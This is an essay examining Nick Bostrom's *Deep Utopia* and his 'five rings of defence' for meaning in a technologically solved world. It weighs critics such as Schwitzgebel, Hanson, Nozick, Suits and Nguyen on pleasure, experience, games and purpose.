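# Nick Bostrom's five rings of defense for meaning in a solved world

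## Why a solved world threatens purpose, and what plasticity assumes

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would make life worth living if technology could achieve almost any result without human effort. Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how machines far more intelligent than people might bring catastrophe. He now supposes that people build such machines safely and use them well. Human labor is then no longer needed, human nature becomes malleable, and people have to work out what, if anything, is left for them to do.

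Bostrom wrote the book as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with one chapter for each day from Monday to Saturday. Students interrupt, three friends argue about the lectures afterwards, and the assigned readings include letters from a fox who wants to improve life in the forest. A dean stops the last lecture before the fictional Bostrom can finish. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, warns readers to expect neither a central thesis nor a conventional conclusion. Bostrom himself said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024) that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia" and does not consist of a thesis and an argument for it. He wants it to prepare people who may one day have to decide what kind of future to aim for, whether in an AI laboratory, a government or some wider deliberation. He also compares the solved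 world to a particle accelerator, because its extreme conditions may separate values that ordinarily occur together, so that people can examine each one on its own.

### From abundance to a plastic world

Daniel S. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* sets out Bostrom's five types of utopia, which differ in how much they leave for people to do. In a governance and cultural utopia, laws and customs are better but the old material problems remain. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are abundant, though people still have to work to put them to use. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to sell their labor. A post-instrumental utopia also removes the need for effort outside paid work. Teeth stay clean without brushing, and a pill or a swarm of microscopic robots provides the benefits of exercise. In a plastic utopia, people can also reconfigure themselves, including their own mental states.

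The step from post-work to post-instrumental matters most for the argument, and Bostrom has a term for what happens on each side of it. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy and considers it a fairly superficial problem. Children and retired people do not work now, as Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) recalls from the book, and nobody considers them failures for it. A society without jobs would need a culture of leisure, with schools that teach people to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. A few occupations might survive because customers want a human in the role. Bostrom's examples, in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, are priests, prostitutes and politicians.

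Deep redundancy is the loss of any practical need for effort, including in leisure and self-improvement. Someone who runs to stay healthy has no reason to run if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep. Nor does anyone need to study Italian in order to speak it if an AI can edit the language into the brain. Calum Chace, a writer on AI who reviewed the book, adds shopping, gardening and collecting antiques to these examples. Such pastimes were supposed to fill the days of people without jobs. Ginevra Davis's explanation, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, is that much of what people call intrinsically valuable has a large instrumental component and loses its appeal when people's presence no longer helps.

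A good enough AI could do the shopping with no new biology, but the learning example needs far more advanced technology. As Bostrom explained to Bi, a machine would have to read the present state of millions, billions or trillions of synapses (the connections between brain cells), interpret what they encode, work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the personality too much, and then physically make those changes. Bostrom thinks this requires mature superintelligence, and that until then the best ways to learn are reading, thinking and talking. Deep redundancy would therefore probably arrive in stages, with shopping becoming unnecessary long before studying does.

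### The threat, step by step

Behind the examples stands a short argument:

1. At technological maturity, people can get almost any result without effort of their own.
2. Much of the purpose in present lives depends on a need for effort.
3. People at technological maturity therefore lose that purpose.

Bostrom defines technological maturity as the state of a civilization whose power over nature is "close to the maximum" it could ever reach. Being close to the maximum is enough for his argument, which requires only that people nearly always have a technological shortcut to the results they want.

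The premise about need rests on what Bostrom means by purpose. In the Clearer Thinking interview he described it as something worthwhile that a person has to work at over some period, using various capacities. People take pride in being a breadwinner, in contributing to society, or at least in being useful to their families. Failing that, they can get fit or redecorate the house. In each case the result depends on the person doing something. Bostrom compares these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Paying the rent and brushing one's teeth are tiresome, but demands like these have always shaped human lives. Bostrom wonders whether people without them would turn into contented "pleasure blobs", or whether something else would give their minds and lives a structure.

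The argument is valid, but it shows only that a solved world would remove the purposes that depend on necessity, without showing how many other purposes there are or how much anyone should mind the loss. Bayesian Investor questions how much the loss matters, pointing out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose altogether. Bostrom mentions this only briefly, although it may be a better answer than the ones he develops at length. Miloš Agatonović (2025), writing in *Humanology*, objects that the thought experiment overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning and values of human life. If he is right, the premise about need becomes stronger, so his objection counts against Bostrom's hopeful answers and leaves the threat to purpose unchanged or worse.

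### What plasticity takes away and what it gives

Plasticity is the assumption that the physical world, human bodies and human minds can be reshaped almost at will. It includes autopotency, the power to change one's own mental states and traits directly. An anxious person with autopotency could stop being anxious without having to meditate, take a walk or see a friend.

Solved and plastic worlds are separate concepts, as Bostrom stressed to Clearer Thinking, though they are easily confused. In a solved world, all practical problems can be handled without human effort. In a plastic world, people can change things, including themselves, as they wish. One could imagine machines that grow all the food, cure all the diseases and keep the peace, but cannot alter a brain. A shy person in that world would have every comfort but would still have to practice talking to strangers. So the last few problems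 on the list, the ones inside people, disappear only if minds are plastic too. The examples of exercise and learning therefore depend on plasticity, even though they are used to make a point about the post-instrumental world.

A reader of Bostrom's book, posting on Goodreads as James, drew two questions from it that show how much plasticity removes. He asks what mental state and what material outcome an activity is supposed to produce, and whether it would be more efficient to produce each directly. He had always pictured utopia as playing video games and building Dyson spheres (vast shells of solar collectors around a star) with his friends. In a plastic world, he could have the fun without playing the games, and the spheres could be built without him and his friends. All that remains of his picture is the wish to do something for its own sake, and to do it with those friends.

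Bostrom's answer begins with the same power. If minds are plastic, people can have far more pleasure than is now available, without the hangover or the ruined health, and can gain the capacity to perceive beauty or grasp truths that are now beyond them. These are the first two of his five rings of defense, and both need autopotency to reach the levels he has in mind.

This double role matters for every objection to the assumption. A critic who denies that minds will ever be so malleable restores some reasons for effort, since people would still have to practice, train and study, but also rules out the most spectacular goods that Bostrom offers as compensation. Anyone who relies on engineered bliss to make up for lost purpose has accepted the technology that removes purpose most thoroughly. There are also halfway positions. If drugs could safely lift mood but nothing could install a skill,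 for instance, the purpose problem would be much milder than the one in the book.

### What stays scarce

Some things remain impossible even at technological maturity, such as traveling faster than light. Some technologies might also be unwise to develop given what people know beforehand, even if they would turn out to be harmless. Notes by the same reader of Bostrom describe a physics experiment that seems to risk destroying the vacuum of space, when running it is the only way to learn that it never could. Other limits come from the nature of human values, as ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary* points out, and status is the main example.

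Status is a positional good, something whose worth depends on how its owner ranks against others. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-meter yacht and the other builds one of 210 meters, the first then needs one of 220 meters, and so on. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Positional goods also help explain why the economist John Maynard Keynes was wrong to predict, almost a century ago, that people four to eight times richer would scarcely need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work perhaps 25% less and have put most of the gain into consumption, much of it meant to keep up with the neighbors.

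Bostrom argues that endless wants will not keep people busy forever, because unmet wants do not create a demand for human labor. Keynes's contemporaries could get more by working more, but in a world where machines do everything better and more cheaply, an extra hour of work buys the owner of the 200-meter yacht nothing. A solved world, on Bostrom's definition, may be full of people who want more than they have but cannot get it by working.

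This seems right as an answer about jobs, but it is incomplete as an answer about purpose, because some positional goods depend on who does the work. A woman who wants to be the fastest runner in her village cannot send a robot to run for her. Scarcity does call for effort here, but only because the villagers have agreed to exclude robots. That brings the case under one of Bostrom's own rings, goals adopted to have something to strive for.

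Control over other people is the second big exception. Technology cannot turn a mountain into candy for one person while also preserving it for a neighbor who likes the view, and it cannot make everyone obey everyone else. Bostrom discusses both exceptions, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks that Bostrom underrates them and that in a wide range of circumstances they keep the world far from solved.

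### Would competition give people something to do?

Schwitzgebel's argument starts from the point that evolution requires only heritable traits that affect reproductive success, and different rates of reproduction. The first advanced AI that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design would found a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their number grows exponentially. Once there are several lineages, or one that branches, they compete, and beings with no interest in reproducing have to compete for resources with those that want to reproduce.

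Expanding into space does not solve the problem, because population can grow much faster than the space within reach. Schwitzgebel grants, for the sake of argument, that these descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light, but that amount is still finite. Suppose, for illustration, that settlers spread outward at a constant speed for two thousand years and their population doubles every century. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, the distance they have covered doubles, so the volume they can reach grows eightfold. Over the same period, the population doubles ten times and becomes about a thousand times larger, so each settler's share of space falls to less than a hundredth of what it was.

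Schwitzgebel argues that nothing would feel plastic in such a world. Anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would face ten thousand other superintelligences with different plans for it. He says the struggle need not be bloody, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might favor artistic taste or benevolence. But he doubts that a future without reproductive competition would be stable, because one exponentially growing lineage is enough to restart the competition, and the inhabitants of the solved world would then have no reason to be bored.

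Bostrom himself raises the danger that population growth will eat up gains in wealth, an idea that goes back to Thomas Malthus. Smith reports his conclusion that somebody would have to control population across national borders, and quotes an older essay in which Bostrom doubted that even rapid space colonization could keep pace with freely multiplying "uploads", meaning minds that run on computers. In the book he treats this as a coordination problem, much like an arms race. Some technologies could make coordination easier and others harder, and much may depend on which kind arrives first. Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom raises Malthus but gives too little analysis for readers to guess whether there is a good answer. That is a fair complaint about the book, but it does less damage to the book's question, because Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he deliberately sets aside the practical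 obstacles to ask what people would do if they overcame them.

If Schwitzgebel is right, the competitors may keep their purpose but lose utopia. They would have something difficult and important to do, but they would also be insecure and, if Malthus is right in the long run, have a falling share of everything. How much they would lose depends on how cooperative the competition is.

For ordinary human beings the bargain looks worse, because the contest over the mountain is between superintelligences and a person could contribute almost nothing to it. As the yacht example also showed, scarcity doesn't guarantee a need for human effort. A world can be full of unsolved problems and not need human beings to solve any of them, so people could lose utopia and still be redundant. They could escape this only by remaking themselves into beings able to compete, which again assumes plasticity. So Schwitzgebel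 has a strong case that the solved world may never arrive or may not last, but a much weaker one that people like us would keep their purpose in either case.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether a solved world would contain people like us at all. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it quite unlikely that creatures like present-day humans would stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world that contains far more capable beings, and he doubts that they would keep their values. He complains that Bostrom asks his question on behalf of people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and has little to offer those who care about honor, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. Hanson thinks that expecting the attitudes of one century to be central in the far future is like the mistake people in the Soviet Union made when they assumed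 that intelligent aliens would be communists. Davis has a related worry that humans who lived to see a plastic world would want to change, and he considers a solved universe run by *Homo sapiens* with desires that evolved on the African savanna a fantasy.

The objection about control is an objection to the forecast, like Schwitzgebel's, and Bostrom can answer it the same way. The objection about values is more serious. Bostrom can reply that he is helping people now decide what to aim for, not predicting what future people will want, and that people now can only use their own values to decide. But that reply does not explain why the values should be those of one academic circle. A warrior aristocrat of a thousand years ago and a Bostrom reader today might agree that pleasure is good and disagree about nearly everything else on the list.

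### Five rings and how they build up

Since the lectures break off without a conclusion, the nearest thing to an answer is a list. Bostrom calls its items "five rings of defence", in the spelling of Anthony Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview for *The Independent*. In order, they are:

1. hedonic valence, or how good an experience feels;
2. experience texture, the content of an experience beyond its pleasantness;
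3. autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake;
4. artificial purpose, a goal adopted in order to have something to strive for;
5. sociocultural entanglement, ties to people and traditions that call for a person's own action.

Summaries of the five rings vary. Cuthbertson picks out cognitive enhancement, which is better understood as a means to richer experience than as a separate ring. Hammerton puts rich experience and artificial purpose in one group of Bostrom's reasons for optimism and a theory of meaning in another. Bostrom himself combined activity and artificial purpose into one step when he went through the values for Clearer Thinking.

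In that interview he also explained how the rings accumulate. He starts from an empty slate, leaves aside the enormous benefit of ending suffering, and adds positive values one at a time, beginning with pleasure and then texture. Each new value joins the earlier ones without replacing them. A person at the fifth ring honors a tradition, enjoys doing so, and perceives its beauty. If sociocultural entanglement turned out to give people no real purpose, they would lose that one addition and keep the other four.

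The blogger Scott Alexander reads the list differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, he takes the worst case to be a life of perfect bliss, which limits how bad a solved world could be. He suggests that people who still object do so because engineered bliss feels like cheating, and that Bostrom's proposals answer people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to bliss with nothing behind it can be content with appreciating great art. Someone who also wants the possibility of failure needs a sport, and someone who wants to make a real difference to others needs something beyond that.

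Alexander's version explains well why the list continues after pleasure, since each new ring addresses a complaint about the previous one. But it makes the early rings look like lesser goods for people who are easily satisfied, and Bostrom does not see them that way. He told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing".

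## Pleasure and the richness of experience

The first ring is positive hedonic valence, the good feeling of an experience regardless of what the experience is about. A person can get it from a hot bath, good news or, at technological maturity, a device that acts directly on the brain. Using such a device is usually called wireheading. Bostrom does not recommend a life of only such pleasure, but he gives three arguments for taking it more seriously than most people do.

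### Dull lives and dangerous drugs

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom remarks that interesting times are often horrible for the people who live through them, and that an uneventful, orderly future can be a great place to live. This explains why a good life might make a dull story. Alexander wishes Bostrom had included a story set in deep utopia, because he is not sure he could write one whose characters outsiders would recognize as living happy, meaningful lives. Such a story wouldn't need to be exciting, but it would need to show readers that the life is a good one. A competent novelist can do that for a contented old gardener in a page or two. If nobody can do it for a person in permanent engineered bliss, that is slight evidence that the life isn't good, though it may only show how hard the life is to picture.

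Warnings about bliss also draw heavily on drug addiction. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that critics have in mind a junkie "sprawled out on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room". Much of what is terrible in that scene is the harm that accompanies the pleasure. The drug damages the man's body, the high wears off and leaves a craving, he cannot stop, and his children go hungry. Mature medicine could prevent the damage and the craving, autopotency would let him stop, and machines could look after the children. Alexander adds that drugs and pornography are tawdry approximations of what a safe version could offer. Someone walking through the woods at sunrise might feel the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity.

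A harder problem is that unpleasant feelings are useful. Bayesian Investor recalls from the book that people born unable to feel pain often have poor health. Bostrom's remedy is an "exoskin", a layer of sensors too thin to see or feel, which would pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. Guilt would need a substitute too, which would be harder to design because guilt makes people attend to what they have done to someone else. Bostrom recognizes this problem in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a message from the reader's possible future self, who promises floods of joy but also warns that all emotions have a function and that "fools will build fools' paradises".

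### Would a changed mind be evidence?

Bostrom's third argument is that critics of hedonism "might easily change their mind" if they could sample the pleasure available at technological maturity. The future self in the letter is more certain and promises that after one day's visit the reader would call the place home.

*Transhumanist Values* (2003) borrows an account of value from the philosopher David Lewis. He held that a person's values are exactly the things they would want to desire if they knew them perfectly and thought about them with full clarity. Nobody alive has known extreme and lasting bliss, so on this account people may already value it without realizing it. Experiencing it temporarily would acquaint them with it, but might also keep them from thinking about it clearly.

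Endorsing an activity is evidence of its value only if the person would not have endorsed it had it been worthless. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* whom Bostrom himself uses as an example, fails this test. Peer has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs and, as Chace recounts, he still exults after hundreds of thousands of them. He would presumably say that carving chair legs was a fine way to spend a century, but he would have said the same of counting paper clips if he had wired himself to exult in that.

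The visitor's report is still the best evidence of how good the bliss feels, and critics who have never felt it probably underestimate it. But the bliss also affects the visitor's judgment, so the report is poor evidence about whether bliss is enough for a life.

A fairer test would let the visitor come home and return to an ordinary mood before deciding. This test is still flawed because, as Bostrom writes in the letter, "the ever-falling soot of ordinary life" covers a great moment within an hour. By then the visitor has lost some of the acquaintance that Lewis's theory requires. An ordinary mood is not neutral either. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people who deliberate about the future should not project onto it features that merely reflect their current level of neurotransmitters, which applies to a blissful visitor as much as to a gloomy critic. Verdicts would carry most weight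 if people gave the same one in both states. Until someone can run that comparison, the prospect of changing one's mind is a reason to stay curious about extreme pleasure, but only a weak reason to believe that nothing else is needed.

### What experience texture adds

Suppose two people feel exactly the same amount of pleasure for an hour. One lies in a dark room with an electrode in her brain and nothing on her mind. The other follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number and delights in seeing why it is true. Anyone who thinks the second hour is better must value something besides valence, because the two hours are equally pleasant. That something is the content of the experience, which Bostrom calls its texture. His examples are appreciating beauty, understanding truths and admiring goodness. Texture can also occur without pleasure, as when a depressed mathematician follows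 the same proof and feels nothing.

A strict hedonist would call the two hours equally good and explain the preference for the proof by its likely benefits, such as a sharper mind next week. Nobody needs those benefits in a solved world, so they complicate the comparison less there. The answer is still disputed, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question what role, if any, the complexity and richness of experience play when valence is set aside.

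How much texture an experience has depends on the person as well as the object. Chace quotes Bostrom's line that, with enough aesthetic sensibility, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks". Alexander imagines people who give themselves the refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, and then beings who can enjoy art as far beyond ours as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. He also mentions that some people call a trip on the drug MDMA the most meaningful experience of their lives, a feeling that a mature technology could produce on demand. This is closer to a counterfeit. A sense of deep insight with no insight behind it has a kind of texture, but people who value understanding want to have understood something.

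Bostrom compares the first two rings combined to heaven. He told Clearer Thinking that in some traditional conceptions, the blessed contemplate perfect goodness in the form of God and feel love and happiness as a result. The contemplation belongs to the second ring and the happiness to the first. Many believers have considered such a life the highest there is, so a life without work or struggle is not obviously contemptible. Aristotle also ranked a life of contemplation highest, more or less, though Bostrom told Bi that he finds it a little funny when philosophers conclude that the best way to be human is to be a philosopher.

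But the comparison also makes utopia seem better than it is. In heaven, the happiness comes from the thing contemplated and is the right response to it. In a plastic world, people can choose their feelings independently of what they contemplate, and feel rapture at a sunset or at a parking lot. Moreover, a believer who looks forward to heaven looks forward to being with God, and may not want the same feelings without him.

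### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) describes a device that could give people any experience they wanted. Scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you do not know that you are in the tank. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in for life, and he offers three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings have made.

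The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". A post on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, explains that a hedonist must accept that life on the experience machine is "no worse for that person" than a real life with as much pleasure. This objection applies fully to Bostrom's first ring if it is taken by itself. But Nozick is arguing against the claim that only pleasure matters, which Bostrom does not make. When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he allowed that happiness could be "precious, perhaps even preeminent" and still be one important thing among others. He also had no objection to short visits to the machine. His view of pleasure is therefore closer to Bostrom's than their reputations suggest.

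People may also be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people are anchored in their present projects, so a very different life can feel like somebody else's. That would make their refusal weaker evidence about what is valuable. But it would not answer Nozick's later example, which doesn't involve switching to a different life. In it, a man is happy because he believes that critics admire his work and that his wife and children love him, but they are all pretending, and few parents would want such a life for their child.

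The second ring does well against this part of the objection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, on his blog Hands and Cities, complains that stories about experience machines leave too much open, including whether you are alone in the simulated world, how wrong you are about it and about the real one, and whether you know that you are inside. A person in utopia who contemplates Euclid's proof can give good answers to all of these questions. She knows what state she is in, she isn't wrong about anything, and her friends may be reading the same page. The proof is just as valid in an experience machine as in a library, and music loses little if it is delivered by electrodes. Admiring goodness requires real people and real deeds, because someone who admires a brave rescue that never took place has made a mistake. If that condition is met, the second ring can offer the contact with reality that the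 machine in Nozick's story cannot.

She still has nothing to do. For Nozick, contact with reality includes "altering it and creating new actuality ourselves", and contemplation alters nothing. Richard Kraut (2024), in a Tanner Lecture, similarly objects that people in the machine would be "merely passive consumers of experience", and someone who reads proofs but never has to find one comes close to that. It is less clear whether she could satisfy the wish to be a certain sort of person. She could truly be intelligent and appreciative, and perhaps loving, but it is hard to see how she could be brave.

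Moving her out of the tank would not help. The Uehiro Oxford Institute post then describes a more sophisticated machine that people share, where they make choices, form relationships and achieve things. Its users would be better off in one respect than a solitary contemplator in the real world, because they act. Nozick also imagined further machines to fill the gaps left by the first. A transformation machine would turn people into whoever they wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced. Together, these come very close to a plastic, solved world. Nozick objected that these machines live our lives for us, and neither pleasure nor texture answers that objection.

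### Does good experience run out?

Even someone content to contemplate might worry about running out of interesting things to contemplate. Bostrom expects people at technological maturity to live for a very long time, and Alexander quotes his suggestion that a few decades of study might permanently exhaust the interest a person can get from Shakespeare. The loss begins early in life, and Bostrom jokes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the toy xylophone they received when they turned one.

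Boredom is the easy part of the problem, because it is a feeling that people with autopotency could switch off. Chace points out that this would not make their lives any less boring. Peer, for example, never feels bored, even though his life is extremely boring. How interesting a life is depends on what it contains, and especially on whether it brings anything new and significant. Bostrom suspects that people value interestingness because a taste for novelty helped their ancestors learn. He also thinks the world as a whole will probably be most interesting around the arrival of machine superintelligence, perhaps for a decade or so, and much less interesting afterwards, since the most important discoveries may be over by then.

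Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become scarce in a very long life, and that people might save some mysteries for special occasions, like the last bottles of a good champagne. Machines could also produce new art faster than anyone could get through it. Alexander reports that if even the possibilities for new art ran out, Bostrom would have people adjust their standards of interest a little, so that they noticed ever finer gradations. This could mean finding more of interest in the world, as a wine taster does when he learns to tell neighboring vineyards apart. But it could also mean that someone edits himself, as Peer did, until the same bottle thrills him every evening, without finding anything new in the wine.

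Bostrom also replies that much of what is good in life never depended on novelty. For example, a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier, and "you can always put another kettle on". People can keep enjoying tea because their thirst and taste for it return, whereas nobody can discover twice that there are infinitely many primes, unless they forget it in between.

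Bostrom also denies that a civilization with nothing important left to discover would be monotonous. It could be like a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns under fixed rules and within fixed limits. A kaleidoscope with twenty pieces that can each take ten positions has a hundred billion billion arrangements, and seeing them all at one a second would take about three trillion years. Yet many of those patterns would look much alike. Interest will outlast the stars if it requires only that something be different, but it may run out within a few centuries if it requires a new kind of thing. After reading Bostrom's many pages on the subject, Bayesian Investor was sure only that he did not know which sort of interestingness he valued, which seems a reasonable conclusion.

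If interest did fade and only the tea remained, the tea drinker would start to resemble J. M. E. McTaggart's imagined oyster, which has a very simple, slightly pleasant and extremely long life. Kraut discusses it alongside Nozick's machine. If the oyster enjoys a thousandth as much pleasure per day as a happy woman who lives to eighty, its total overtakes hers after eighty thousand years, and someone who counts only pleasure has to say that it has had the better life. The second ring gives Bostrom a way to resist the comparison, since a tea drinker, unlike an oyster, can notice the steam and the taste and remember other mornings. This works only if the texture of experience fades less with repetition than discovery does. Some people love a piece of music as much after fifty years as they did at first, but we don't know whether that could last for five hundred.

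## Activity for its own sake and goals adopted to have something to do

Someone who contemplates Euclid's proof in perfect happiness still has nothing to do, and Bostrom's next two rings give that person something to do. The third ring, autotelic activity, is activity done for its own sake, and it needs no goal. A woman who walks by a river just to walk can turn back whenever she wants, because she isn't trying to reach anywhere. The fourth ring, artificial purpose, is a goal that someone adopts for the sake of striving toward it. Golf needs such a goal, because swinging a club without trying to get the ball anywhere isn't golf.

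Bostrom treated autotelic activity and artificial purpose together on Clearer Thinking, reasoning that people in utopia could set themselves arbitrary goals, which would make possible the activity of pursuing them. That is true of golf, but a person can also enjoy a walk for its own sake without any goal. Conversely, a man who decides to run a marathon to give his year some structure has an artificial purpose, but his running isn't autotelic if he dislikes every training run.

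Alexander pictures an English aristocrat who has his tea, walks the dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. Only the snooker requires a goal. Alexander thinks the man is probably pretty happy and notes that nobody accuses him of wireheading. But the day takes little effort, and Bostrom's definition of purpose requires sustained effort. A walk with the dog hardly qualifies, though a difficult game comes closer.

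Given plasticity, the woman by the river has no reason to go for a walk if all she wants is calm, because autopotency lets her produce that feeling directly. But if she wants to walk, no machine can do it for her. So the third ring adds something to the first two only if doing a thing has value beyond the experience of doing it. Nozick thought it does, while a strict hedonist would disagree. Bostrom made the point conditional, saying that these activities are available "if we think various forms of activities are intrinsically valuable".

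### Golf, Everest and the permitted means

Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, and a golfer who did could drop it into all 18 holes by hand or have a machine do so. Bostrom's solution is to make limits on the means part of the goal. The golfer's goal is to get the ball into the holes with a club, so a machine that places it there doesn't achieve her goal.

At technological maturity, the rules of golf would have to cover the golfer as well as her clubs and strokes. A robot can swing a club, so she must require that she play the strokes herself. In a plastic world, an AI could still edit a champion's swing into her brain overnight, so if she wants to learn putting gradually, she has to rule that out too.

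Climbing Everest has the same structure. The Independent, presenting Bostrom's idea, says there is "no inherent need" to climb it, and anyone who only wants the view should take a helicopter. Alexander observes that people already consider the helicopter cheating, and that its existence doesn't spoil the climb. He adds that utopia would offer two more shortcuts, teleportation to the summit and a body that can climb Everest in half an hour without breaking a sweat. Teleportation skips the climb, as the helicopter does. The enhanced body is a harder case, because its owner still climbs the mountain with his own hands and feet and loses only the difficulty. A climber who wants difficulty must therefore decide how strong she will let herself be.

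### The Grasshopper's utopia

Bostrom's account of golf follows the definition of playing a game that the philosopher Bernard Suits gave in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue about games and the good life. Suits summarizes game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full, four-part definition, a player tries to bring about some state of affairs, using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones, and the player accepts them just because they make the activity possible. Because of this last condition, a hiker who takes the long way round a meadow to spare the orchids isn't playing a game, even though she follows a rule that makes her less efficient.

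Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games* reprints an exchange from the book between two men who are both heading for C, only one of whom is playing a game. The first is hurrying to a concert there and cannot see why anyone should tell him to avoid B. The second explains that he likes trying to get from A to C before Robinson does, without going through B, and concludes that someone must have mistaken the concertgoer for a competitor.

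Suits went on to imagine a society in which machines read people's minds and build a house for anyone who thinks of one. John Danaher (2018), in *The Utopia of Games*, explains that everything people do there would count as a game. Anyone who hunts for food, builds a house by hand or does scientific research is choosing to accept an obstacle, because a machine could deliver the same result. Danaher calls these activities "games by default" and contrasts them with "games by design", such as chess, which are games in any society. If default games count, Bostrom's fourth ring includes much of what people now do for a living, such as carpentry, and a utopian could spend her life doing it.

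Suits thought that such a life of games was the ideal of human existence. Danaher's post examines an objection by another philosopher, Christopher Yorke, which he reconstructs as follows:

1. A vision of utopia can move people only if they can understand what it would be like.
2. Nobody can understand what Suits's utopia would be like.
3. Suits's utopia therefore cannot move people.

Yorke first supports the second premise by arguing that Suits excludes nearly every game we know. Nobody suffers harm in Suits's utopia, which rules out boxing. Players behave well, which Yorke takes to exclude Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to one's allies. The games also cannot be boring, which rules out tic-tac-toe, because it has a known best strategy, and snakes and ladders, because it is pure luck. Even chess is excluded, since players with endless time would master it. Yorke thinks Suits cannot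 fall back on default games, because Suits worried about boredom and urged people to start designing the utopian games now.

Danaher replies that perfect medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and that a bluff in Diplomacy isn't a lie because nobody at the table expects the truth. He adds that a single game may grow dull without harm if people can keep inventing others, and that a machine's solution to chess might be too complex for any human player to understand. This last reply assumes that human minds stay roughly as they are, but in Bostrom's plastic world players could enlarge their minds until they understood the solution. Those who still wanted to play would have to choose not to. That is odd, but it is the same kind of choice as not taking the helicopter.

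Yorke also argues that a society with no practical needs at all would make sense only to beings very unlike us. Danaher thinks Suits more likely meant a society in which many such needs are gone but some remain, and he suggests looking at the very rich for a rough idea of it. That answer helps Suits more than Bostrom, whose technological maturity is a more extreme condition. But Yorke's first premise is also less of a threat to Bostrom, who says he isn't promoting a utopia. If nobody could picture the result of a political program, that would be a defect in the program, but for an inquiry into what people value it is mostly an inconvenience.

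### Caring about the ball

Suits's definition doesn't explain why a golfer who knows that it doesn't matter where the ball ends up may care about little else for four hours. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains this by distinguishing between achievement play and striving play, a distinction he restates for his critics in *The opacity of play* (2021). In achievement play, people have a lasting interest in winning, while in striving play they take on a temporary interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. Striving players reverse the usual order by using the goal as a means to the effort.

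A striving player may have to put this larger purpose out of mind to become absorbed, just as people trying to relax usually fail if they keep checking whether they are relaxed. So during the match a striving player can look just like someone who lives to win. Nguyen borrows a test from a commentator, Stephanie Patridge. Suppose a professional athlete is still winning but quits because the sport is no longer enjoyable. A pure achievement player would have no reason to stop, so the athlete must have been a striving player.

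Nguyen doesn't think players are always so single-minded. At a board game evening, he may notice that his best move would ruin a beginner's night, step back and choose a different one, then return to trying to win. He calls such a player a "flickering" agent. People in a solved world would need to do something similar on a large scale. They would know that their games had no practical consequences, and would need to forget it often enough to play well.

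This makes striving play better suited to a solved world than achievement play, because everyone can struggle even if only a few can win. But the striving player must want the struggle itself. If she wants only the feeling of being absorbed, a machine could give her that directly, and golf would be a slower way to get what the second ring already provides.

Bostrom calls the goals of golf "random", but Nguyen is more convincing on this point. He argues in *Games and the Art of Agency* that a game's rules and goals specify a way of acting for the player to take on, and that designers are artists whose medium is these ways of acting. Golf's makers could have chosen a bigger hole or a better stick, but playing would then have been a different experience. Hammerton reports that Bostrom suggests AI could design challenges that use people's enhanced abilities. If Nguyen is right, those challenges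 might differ in quality as much as novels do.

### When everyone knows who will win

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He thinks weightlifting, for example, is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. Suppose a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect regimen and predict exactly how much he will lift in two years. A few people with the right genes would then compete to follow the program most faithfully, and one of them could lose the gold because he missed a session for his mother's funeral.

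Team games would be harder to predict, because chance events such as gusts of wind would leave the forecast at, say, a 78.6% chance that the Red Sox win. But if athletes had robot bodies, the richest owner would win, and if they had engineered genes, the contest would be decided before they were born. Alexander expects "talent" to come to mean skill at arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage, and thinks keeping sport fair might require a surveillance state.

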